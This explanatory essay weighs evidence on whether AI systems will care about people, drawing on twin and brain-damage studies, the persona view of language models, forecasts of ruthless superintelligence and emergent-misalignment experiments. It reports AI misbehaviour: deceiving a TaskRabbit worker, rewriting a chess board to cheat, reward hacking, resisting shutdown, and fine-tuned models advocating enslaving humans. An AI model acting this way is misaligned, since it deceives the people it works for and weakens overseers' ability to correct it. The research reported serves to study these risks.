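### Callous traits in twins

Researchers use twins to estimate how much inherited differences contribute to these traits. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely, genes probably explain part of the difference between children. A simple estimate is

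heritability = 2 × (*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. Correlations of 0.75 and 0.40, for example, would give a heritability of 70%.

*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used a more elaborate model to analyse 8,958 pairs of twins. At ages 7, 9, 12 and 16, the twins' mothers rated them for callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the children's baseline level of these traits and 43.6% of the variation in how that level changed as they grew up.

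Other studies support this. Viding, Price and colleagues (2013), in *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, note that twin studies routinely put the heritability of callous behaviour above 50%. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* summarises earlier research in which teachers rated seven-year-olds. In that research, the heritability of elevated callous traits was 67% (uncertainty range 47% to 87%). The heritability of antisocial behaviour was 81% in callous children and 30% in the others, though the uncertainty ranges for these two estimates overlap.

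These numbers describe differences within a population, so they don't measure how much of a person's concern comes from genes. Genes build our hands, yet the number of fingers has low heritability, because most people who have fewer than ten lost them in accidents. The numbers also don't prove that upbringing is unimportant, because few children in an ordinary twin study grow up in conditions bad enough to show how much concern depends on care. And we can't infer from a heritability of 76.5% whether a small genetic change has a large effect, because heritability measures the genes' share of the variation, not how large the variation is.

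Weak concern for others may have more than one cause. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, describe the hypothesis that callous children with little anxiety owe their traits mainly to their genes, while those with a lot of anxiety have adapted to abuse or other hardship. They say few researchers had tested this directly.

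### Brain damage early in life

In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two patients, aged 20 and 23, with early damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. *The role of medial prefrontal cortex in early social cognition*, a review that discusses their work, reports that such patients had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour. They stole, were violent towards people and property, and thought about moral dilemmas mainly from a self-centred point of view, a pattern that closely resembled psychopathy.

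People who suffer similar damage as adults also become insensitive to punishment and to the future consequences of their actions, but their moral reasoning is less impaired than that of people injured in infancy. Since the adults had learned moral rules before their injury, this suggests that the damaged area matters for learning those rules as well as for acting on them.

*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which brain damage earlier in life led to milder intellectual problems but worse social and moral ones. According to *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, two doctors in 1948 described a patient with very early prefrontal damage and called the condition a "primary social defect". Location matters too, because damage to the lower and middle parts of the prefrontal cortex disrupts social development and is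 more disabling than damage to the upper outer part, which mostly affects planning and self-control.

Cases like these are the best evidence that intelligence can survive the loss of concern. But there are few of them, and doctors may be more likely to write up a child who becomes violent than one who has a similar injury and grows up kind. The patients also ignored punishment and future consequences, which leads to bad decisions for oneself as well as harm to others, so their behaviour may reflect a general failure to learn from experience. The cases don't directly support Byrnes's theory, since the injuries were to the prefrontal cortex and he places the social circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. And losing part of the prefrontal cortex is a major injury, so it tells us little about the effect of small changes.

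### Children raised in institutions

Evidence about upbringing is harder to interpret. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reviews research on children who lived in institutions or other care outside their homes. On average, they had more callous traits than children in the general population. But the studies generally lacked measurements from before the children entered care, so they can't establish that the care caused these traits. The traits could also affect the care. For example, a callous child may be harder to look after and so move from one foster home to another.

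A trial in Romania, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, dealt with this problem by randomly assigning children to move to foster families or stay in institutional care. It began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, who were 22 months old on average. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the researchers made the assignments by drawing names from a hat. They also recruited 72 children who lived with their own families, for comparison.

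*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that, at 16, children who had gone to foster families were less irritable than those who had not. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that early care affects behaviour many years later. It is only indirect evidence about concern for others, since an irritable teenager may still care a great deal about other people. The trial also compared foster care with severe deprivation, a much larger difference than exists between most childhoods.

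### How broad is the target?

People grow up with different genes, languages, religions and kinds of family, and most of them turn out reasonably considerate towards the people around them. We would expect this if the mechanisms behind concern tolerated a lot of variation. The clearest failures of concern involve major brain damage, and the children in the Bucharest trial had been extremely neglected. So there is fairly strong evidence that human concern depends on particular mechanisms, but only weak evidence that small changes destroy it.

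Most people care about others, but this doesn't show that concern is easy to produce in other kinds of mind. Humans share one basic brain design, and Tooby and Cosmides argued that inherited psychological differences are mostly differences of degree within it. Suppose a machine has 100 dials, each of which must point to the correct fifth of its range. In people, every dial starts near the middle of that fifth, and ordinary genetic variation moves it only slightly, so nearly everyone would have a working machine. But if someone set the dials at random, the chance that all of them would be correct is 0.2^100, or about one in 10^70.

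This shows how concern for others could be reliable among people and still rare among possible minds. It isn't an estimate of AI developers' chances, because they don't set their dials at random. Natural selection may also have made human development especially robust to the disturbances our ancestors often faced, such as illness and ordinary genetic differences. We can't assume that concern would survive changes that no human brain has undergone.

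The same limit applies to the pessimists' evidence. People with psychopathic traits also have human brains, so they aren't evidence that a different kind of mind would be callous. They do show that intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for others. But although a human brain needs certain circuits in order to care, other kinds of mind may not need the same ones.

### Behaving well without caring

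How people behave also depends on what happens to them if they behave badly. Sanz-García and colleagues combined samples from the general population, including people with jobs and university students. Most psychopathic people could be free even if about a fifth of American prisoners are psychopathic, which is one common estimate. Suppose that, out of 100,000 adults, 1,000 are psychopathic and 1,000 are in prison. If a fifth of the prisoners are psychopathic, then 200 psychopathic people are in prison and the other 800 are free.

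Some of the 800 will have broken the law without getting caught. Still, it is reasonable to think that many people with psychopathic traits mostly obey it, because they value a job and a good reputation more than anything they could steal. If so, an agent that doesn't care about others can still be safe to live with, provided that behaving well is in its interest.

Incentives have limits, though. Byrnes says a former boss, whom he considers a sociopath, went on to run research at a major American university and has held government posts. He takes this as a sign that even good institutions are vulnerable to capable people who care only about themselves. Incentives also depend on other people's motives. The threat of prison works because enough police officers and judges take their duties seriously, and because no ordinary criminal is strong enough to defeat them all. Developers have a similar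 advantage over present AI agents because they can retrain them or shut them down, but they might not have it over a superintelligence.

### What culture changes

People have disagreed widely about who deserves concern. Byrnes points out that most people in history accepted slavery and massacres, though they knew the victims had feelings. Human brains have changed little in the past few thousand years, so learning must explain much of the spread of concern to strangers. This suggests that the same basic drives can support very different moralities, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach an AI good values.

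Byrnes's account explains how a culture can narrow concern as well as widen it. Sympathy may fail if we don't think about someone, or if we see them as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person. It may also fail if we believe they are doing fine. Watching a friend suffer is unpleasant, which gives us a motive to look away or find an excuse. A society that keeps slaves can supply such excuses in advance, for example by teaching that slaves are content.

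Some differences between cultures may be smaller than they look. Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, studied 2,085 people in 16 countries. They wrote 25 short descriptions of acts and traits, such as being trustworthy, having many skills or being physically attractive. One group rated how positively they would view another person who fitted each description. A separate group rated how proud they would feel if they fitted each description themselves.

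The two sets of ratings matched closely. Within each country, the average correlation between pride and other people's approval was 0.82, and no country's figure was below 0.72. Pride also tracked the approval of people in other countries, with an average correlation of 0.75. Squaring these figures suggests that local approval could account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in pride, and foreign approval for a little over half. So people in different countries largely agreed about what deserved admiration. In several countries, participants felt less pride than the general pattern predicted in a scenario about knocking out an opponent in a fight, perhaps because they lived in peaceful societies.

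Sznycer and colleagues argue that cultures differ in what people admire, but that the mechanism that turns admiration into pride is the same everywhere. Later research found a similar pattern in 10 small-scale societies with very different ways of life. In Estrada's article on that research, Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that others value. This is close to Byrnes's idea of Approval Reward, and the researchers arrived at it independently of the debate about AI. But being proud of being admired isn't the same as caring about others, and many of the things people admire, such as good looks, have nothing to do with kindness.

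Byrnes has a rule of thumb for telling learning from instinct. He suspects learning when a habit differs between cultures, and innate drives when people in the same culture differ in how much they want something. The desire for status looks innate by both tests, because it seems to exist in every culture and is stronger in some people than in others. The rule isn't conclusive, since two people in the same town can have very different childhoods, but the twin studies give it some support.

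The usual reply to those who emphasise culture is that moral learning depends on motives the child already has. A child may discover that adults praise honesty, but unless praise feels good, the child has only learned a fact about adults, to use when convenient. The patients who suffered brain damage in infancy fit this reply, because they had normal basic intelligence but still failed to absorb ordinary morality. The reply works well against the idea that children become kind through instruction alone, but it is weaker as an argument about AI, because developers can supply their own rewards and a language model learns from people who have already absorbed a morality.

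An innate desire for approval would also not determine most of a person's values. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, and that the desire to fit in can make someone honest in one group and ruthless in another. One of his readers, who had always been extremely unselfish, describes deliberately replacing the imagined audience whose approval they sought with a fictional character they chose. The reader says they soon began to feel proud of things they did for their own benefit.

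## When it is sound to reason from human minds to AI

In arguments about AI, anthropomorphism is the mistake of expecting an AI to have a human trait even though whatever causes that trait in people is missing. By this definition, whether it is a mistake to describe an AI in human terms depends on the trait and on how developers made the system.

### Predicting other minds from our own

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, gave the classic warning against using ourselves as a model for AI. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, and we still predict other minds by imagining ourselves in their place. He and Soares later suggested that empathy originated in this shortcut. We can allow for differences, such as the other person being angry or believing something false, but the shortcut works only because our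 brain closely resembles theirs.

We rarely notice how much we assume other people share with us. Yudkowsky points out that anthropologists don't report as news that the people of a newly discovered tribe eat food and tell each other stories. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* adds that a coffee cup means much the same to one person as to another, so people can understand what others do with it. An AI that reached human-level ability by a different route might not share this background, so people could find it hard to understand even if it hid nothing.

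Both trust in an AI and fear of it can rest on the mistake of assuming that it would react as a person would. The more familiar case is trusting an AI because a wise person in its position would be kind. But an AI that resents its servitude, despises people as inferior or longs to rule them is also a human character. In the film *The Matrix*, an AI called Agent Smith seems cold until stress makes him lose his composure, and then his face shows disgust as a human face would. A real AI would react that way only if something in its design or training had caused it to.

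An AI without human emotions could still be dangerous. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against picturing AI either as a person who hates us or as a machine like a runaway lawnmower. It describes a new kind of entity that is indifferent to people and may kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Such an AI might take power because power would be useful, without enjoying it. That prediction relies on instrumental convergence, so it could hold even if AIs lack a human lust for power.

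### A test of shared causes

A human trait gives us reason to expect the same trait in an AI if the process that produced it in people is also at work in the AI, or if the AI contains a copy of the results. If neither is true, the AI may still have the trait, since something else could produce it, just as wings evolved separately in bats and bees. But we would need a separate argument to expect it, because the human example would not be evidence.

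Hunger fails the test because a language model has neither a body that runs out of fuel nor the circuits that evolved in people to make this unpleasant. It can still write as if it had both. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that when someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". (Marks, Lindsey and Olah all work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) An AI agent might still try to secure electricity, but it would do so because its task required it.

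It is less clear whether an AI would want revenge. People probably evolved the desire for it because those with a reputation for retaliating were less likely to be cheated or attacked. A chess program has no such history and won't hold a grudge against someone who beats it. A language model also lacks that history, but it has learned from many stories in which victims strike back, so it may have copied the pattern.

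People are honest partly because liars lose friends and, if Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, because just imagining a friend's disappointment is unpleasant. Language models learn from a great deal of honest writing, and developers usually try to reward honest answers. But the same writing also contains many lies, and raters can reward only what looks honest to them. We therefore have some reason to expect humanlike honesty from models in ordinary conversation, but less where nobody could detect a lie, because people's honesty in private may depend on an inner reward that developers haven't reproduced.

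An AI can behave much like a curious person for a different reason. People enjoy learning things they will never use. An AI that plans has a reason to gather information whatever its goal, because better predictions lead to better plans. For example, a coding agent searching through files for what it needs to make a repair may look curious, but it might stop once more information no longer helped, while a curious person would keep reading.

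### Copying the results of human psychology

Yudkowsky wrote his warning long before companies began building AI assistants from human text. In pretraining, a form of imitative learning, a model learns to do what people do by predicting what they would do. To predict how an angry letter will continue, it must represent something about anger. It can therefore acquire some features of human psychology without the evolution, body or childhood that produced them in people.

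Marks and colleagues argue that a pretrained model has learned to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and the AIs of science fiction. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this view, someone chatting with Claude is dealing mainly with a character, much as a reader of *Hamlet* is dealing with Hamlet and not with Shakespeare. They acknowledge that others proposed the idea first.

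Under the theory, each training example is evidence of the Assistant's character, so the theory predicts what else a model will learn from it. Suppose developers want a model to keep certain instructions secret. Training it to reply that it doesn't know of any instructions also teaches it that the Assistant lies, whereas training it to reply that it can't discuss them teaches it only that the Assistant is discreet. Similarly, a child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act.

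Some of the evidence is behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and then reasoned less well. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding a goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips. That goal is common in stories about AI, and it is hard to see how training could have rewarded it.

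Evidence from inside the models suggests that the comparison to humans is more than a figure of speech. Researchers found a pattern of activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists before fine-tuning, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. We would expect this if fine-tuning had selected a character that the model could already simulate.

Models also make errors that no ordinary person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novelist who gives a character a false belief out of ignorance. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If humanlike behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is only a flaw in how the model plays the character, then no behaviour can count against the theory. Barnett and colleagues found the same fault in the pessimists' account of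 alien drives.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the persona view to challenge predictions of inevitable catastrophe. He says pessimists wrongly assume that a model will pursue one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He thinks training mostly selects among humanlike personas and can teach a model how to go about its work as well as what to achieve.

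Amodei considers misalignment a real risk, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable. He thinks a model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals, or have the personality of someone who enjoys being an evil mastermind.

The persona view therefore makes some human fears about AI reasonable again. A model that has learned how people react to forced labour might portray the Assistant as resentful, whether or not it feels anything, though it would be silly to worry that a chess program resents its owner. Partly for this reason, Marks and colleagues recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it deserved moral consideration. In their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 hasn't expressed resentment towards Anthropic, but it has expressed discomfort at being a commercial product.

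### What might lie behind the persona

Even if the Assistant is humanlike, the model that produces it may not be. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, an alien mind plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could one day stop. Others hold the opposite view, that the model is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

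Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches between personas. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, so someone who examined only the personas would find no dishonesty, even though the system as a whole would be deceiving the user.

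Experiments haven't settled which picture is right. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. This is evidence against the view that the model contains a hidden agent that is always pursuing its own goals.

Another experiment counts against the idea that a fine-tuned model only predicts text. Researchers wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the message from just before the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The missing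 word was part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside its own responses. Marks and colleagues say the model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas where it can, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But agents that learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone had no human characters to reuse. If developers rely more on such training, especially for tasks unlike anything in human writing, the persona view could become a poor guide. They had not noticed this change in 2025, when training after pretraining grew substantially.

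### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), accepts that present language models are not ruthless. His forecast is about artificial superintelligence, or ASI. He expects it to lie, cheat and steal whenever this is useful to it, and to be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that can run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, isn't choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
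2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that will bring about a future it wants, as a consequentialist agent does, or it imitates people.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already done, so it can't produce a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence will therefore depend on consequentialist search.
5. Consequentialist search is ruthless unless designers build in something to prevent it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.
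6. So, without a technical breakthrough, a superintelligence will be ruthless.

Byrnes thinks the danger of ruthlessness comes from a search for any means that will work, and not only from the absence of human instincts. As he notes, a clod of earth also lacks those instincts but isn't ruthless. If the objective is to make people happy, for example, drugging them by force may score well, and an agent penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

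Byrnes says that researchers who built reinforcement-learning agents before language models became dominant constantly saw their agents find unintended ways to get reward. A mild example is the simulated claw that hovered in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping an object. People also search for ways to get what they want, but he thinks evolution made them less ruthless by giving them social instincts.

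To explain why imitation isn't enough, Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans, with roughly the same brains they have now and nobody to teach them, invented writing, science and industry. He thinks present language models could never do the same, because they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep and to build those ideas into their weights. He argues that errors would accumulate without a test of what works, but that using such a test would gradually turn the models into agents that pursue success on it, and the influence of human text would fade.

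A calculation shows how it could fade. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of human text, and each round of learning in the box adds 10 units of its own material. After 90 rounds, human text makes up 100/(100 + 900), or 10%, of everything the model has learned from. After 990 rounds, the figure is 1%.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI. If it comes from modified language models instead, he thinks they will need the same kind of search and will also become ruthless.

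### Can imitation supply the missing instincts?

A reader objected to Byrnes that people invented writing, so a perfect imitation of people could invent things too. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone as they are today, and as they are after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process by which they learn. After reading the diaries of 1,000 students, he said, it would know the subject and all the usual misunderstandings, but it still couldn't develop a new subject by itself.

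Byrnes's claim is about present methods and does not prove that imitation must fail. It is also hard to check. Amodei writes that models have begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, but Byrnes could accept this, because he is talking about long chains of discoveries in which each depends on the last. An AI that built up a new field over many months without human help would be better evidence.

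Another reader questioned whether there are only two explanations, since people also learn a great deal from being surprised, which seems to be neither imitation nor a search for ways to get what they want. A different participant answered that, after decades of research, these are the only two methods known to work. Even if that is true, one system can use both. A model might imitate a conscientious engineer who searches hard for a solution but never considers poisoning a rival. It would then search only among options that such a person would be willing to take.

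Several readers defended this possibility. One suggested that reinforcement learning on a humanlike base might produce a consequentialist agent that keeps humanlike goals. Another proposed training the model's character throughout its development. In the calculation above, if one of the 10 units in each round were character training, its share of the total would approach 10% instead of falling towards zero. This second reader thought it more than 50% likely that such methods would give us "nice AIs", but was less confident about a superintelligence.

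Byrnes doubts that niceness would survive unlimited learning of this kind, because whatever test drives the learning would eventually dominate. The calculation can't settle this, since a small amount of training may have a large influence if nothing opposes it, and very little if every other reward pushes the other way. The result depends on how often bad character helps the model succeed at the other tasks. If lying regularly helps, 10% may be far too little, but it may be enough if honest work succeeds just as well.

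The forecast is therefore most plausible for a superintelligence that has spent a long time learning on its own from rewards for success. It hardly applies to present assistants if, as Byrnes thinks, they get most of their abilities from human text. Whether it applies to the first human-level systems depends on how much of their ability comes from imitation and how much from such rewards. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether more training on rewards will make models less like human characters. Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether developers could prevent this.

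### The psychopath analogy

Byrnes's word "sociopath" recalls the comparison newspapers have often made between AI and psychopaths. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) examines this comparison and asks whether psychopaths and AI agents could be morally or criminally responsible for what they do. She finds that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but can reason well about how to achieve their goals. Her comparison covers only "successful" psychopaths, who are callous without being reckless, and AI agents that pursue assigned goals as effectively as possible.

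As Nerantzi points out, psychopaths and AIs lack moral emotions for different reasons. A psychopath is a conscious human being who could in principle feel guilt, while an AI, as far as anyone can show, feels nothing. So we cannot use findings about how common or heritable psychopathy is to predict how often AIs will be callous.

The analogy also fails for motives. Nerantzi describes both psychopathic people and AI agents as self-interested, but by her account an AI agent pursues goals that people have given it and can't reconsider them. A callous person still wants comfort, money and status, which employers and courts can take away. An AI that cared only about proving theorems would mind losing the computers it needs for the work, but it wouldn't care about disgrace. We can't assume that the incentives that keep many psychopathic people within the law would work on such an AI.

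Human cases can also falsely reassure us. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio described a businessman called Elliot, whose emotions became flat after a tumour and surgery damaged his frontal lobes. He could still reason, but he struggled with decisions as trivial as choosing a doctor's appointment. Feelings apparently help the human brain rank options. A chess program ranks moves without feelings, so Elliot's case gives us no reason to expect an unfeeling AI to be indecisive.

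Language models fit the analogy in one respect. Jack Abbott, a convict diagnosed as a psychopath, wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and his imagination. This is roughly how a language model learns about emotions. But Abbott also had ordinary human drives, which didn't come from books, and nobody knows what, if anything, serves the same function in a model.

### Lessons from the search for talking apes

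Applying any of these ideas to real systems requires reliable observations of their behavior. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that research on scheming has often fallen short of this, and compare it to attempts to teach apes human language.

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and seemed to have invented a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded the sessions and counted Nim's signs, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly demanded an orange, in no particular order. Funding for the research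 collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming. Many claims depend on anecdotes. Studies often lack a comparison that would rule out more ordinary explanations. Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming. And they tend to describe results in terms of what a model "wants" or "understands" even when the experiment doesn't justify that language.

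In a widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test designed to block bots, and claimed to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as good evidence, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just be bad moves.

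They also suggest adding a comparison to some studies. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and later tell it to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. The researchers could also tell the model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model is inconsistent just as often about the desserts, its resistance to shutdown may reflect contradictory instructions rather than a desire to survive.

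Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger of scheming seriously. They don't conclude that it is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems. Their standards should apply to reassuring evidence too. A model's kind words are also only anecdotal evidence until someone has counted how often it behaves kindly and checked whether it was just following a cue.

They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. In their view, the performance doesn't predict how the actor will behave outside that scene. Marks and colleagues also compare models to actors, but they expect the Assistant's character to predict its behaviour in new situations, because training has given the model one main part to play. Researchers can test this by checking whether traits they measure in one set of situations reappear in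 very different ones. Even if an AI agent is only playing a part, it can do real damage if it has access to a company's computers.

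## How misaligned the systems built so far are

Language models are the first systems whose misbehaviour researchers can trace to its causes, at least roughly. The reward fully explains some faults, such as flattery in a model whose raters rewarded it. Other faults look human because they appear alongside vices that usually accompany them in people, though nobody trained the model in those vices. A fault looks alien if neither the reward nor human example would have led anyone to expect it. Developers can correct a reward once they notice the problem, and people have long experience of one another's vices, but an alien fault could turn up anywhere.

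### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer containing insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" here describes behaviour, since the experiment measured what the model wrote and not whether it had a goal.

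In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that the bad examples didn't have to be code. They generated thousands of questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers stayed well behaved. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

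In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in four smaller models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice about the same subjects. They then asked eight open-ended questions, collected 30 answers to each, and had another language model grade them. Copies trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers between 16.7% and 35.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.42%, or one answer in 240, for copies trained on good advice.

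*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates from a broader test of 168 questions outside the training subject, each answered eight times. After training on medical advice, 26.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

These percentages depend on where researchers draw the line. Vetter and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it made reasonable sense and the grader gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested cut-offs between 50 and 90, and the rates changed but the difference between models before and after fine-tuning remained. The rates also depend on the questions, some of which are likely to draw out misaligned answers. One of the standard ones asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. So the contrast with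 the control copies is reliable, but a rate of 35% doesn't mean that a third of ordinary conversations would produce misaligned answers.

The reward alone can't explain this. Training encouraged bad advice about cars, and the model moved on to bank robbery.

### Did the models learn to play a villain?

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into patterns that are easier to interpret. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and after training that rewarded wrong answers, some described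 themselves in those thoughts as having a "bad boy persona".

Vetter and colleagues found similar patterns in their smaller models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than any of their fine-tuning did. Randomly chosen patterns had an average effect of 0.2% or less in the three models where they tried them. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the important patterns, and found stories about villains and domination.

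These findings fit the persona view, which holds that a model draws its characters from human writing. But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the villain texts, the models didn't reliably become misaligned. They did when fine-tuned on the same material after a language model had turned it into questions and answers. The experiment doesn't show why. Reading about a villain may teach a model what villains are like, whereas answering as one teaches it what the Assistant is like. Or something in the phrasing of AI-written text may cause the misalignment.

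Models trained on bad examples don't always describe themselves as misaligned, which suggests that the training doesn't simply turn them into villains. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples. They showed each resulting model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned AI every time.

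Yet those last three models also gave harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model 350 questions ten times each. The model trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the legal model to 92% and the security model to 97%. These rates are higher than the share of answers that were harmful, because a question counts if any of its ten answers is harmful. If every answer has the same independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, so 65% corresponds to a *p* of about 10%, and 97% to about 30%. Those are still high rates for models that identify as aligned. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers next to a substitute, it picked its own as the more typical 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful.

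Many people behave badly and think well of themselves, so the same mismatch in a model doesn't make its misbehavior unlike a human's. But the mismatch is evidence against the idea that every kind of bad training data produces the same malicious character. It also means developers can't find out whether a model is misaligned by asking it.

### Models trained on human vices

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) began with human vices instead of bad code. The Dark Triad is psychologists' name for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). The researchers first gave 318 adults questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games to see which behaviours went with each trait.

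They then turned standard personality questionnaires into training examples. Each example paired a statement with the answer that someone with an extreme form of the trait would give, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements, and a combined set had about 140. Each set also had a counterpart with the opposite answers. The researchers fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on each of the eight sets separately, which produced 56 versions.

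In some of the test's dilemmas, causing harm would serve a greater good. In others, the harm would be wrong whether judged by a rule against harming people or by its consequences. In a separate task, each model had three chances to profit from a lie at someone else's expense. The table shows the averages that Lulla and colleagues report.

| Version | Accepts harm for a greater good | Accepts harm that both standards reject | Lies, out of three chances |
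|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 49.6% | 22.3% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 71.2% | 54.0% | 1.43 |
| Narcissistic | 67.5% | 40.3% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic | 70.6% | 50.2% | 1.53 |
| All three traits | 71.9% | 44.3% | 1.44 |

None of the training statements told a model to lie or to accept harm in a dilemma. The pattern of faults also partly matched the pattern in people. On an empathy questionnaire, the Machiavellian versions scored much lower than the original models on responding normally to other people's pain, but about the same on working out what others feel (3.63 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). The narcissistic versions scored higher than the originals on working out what others feel, and more narcissistic volunteers also tended to score higher on this.

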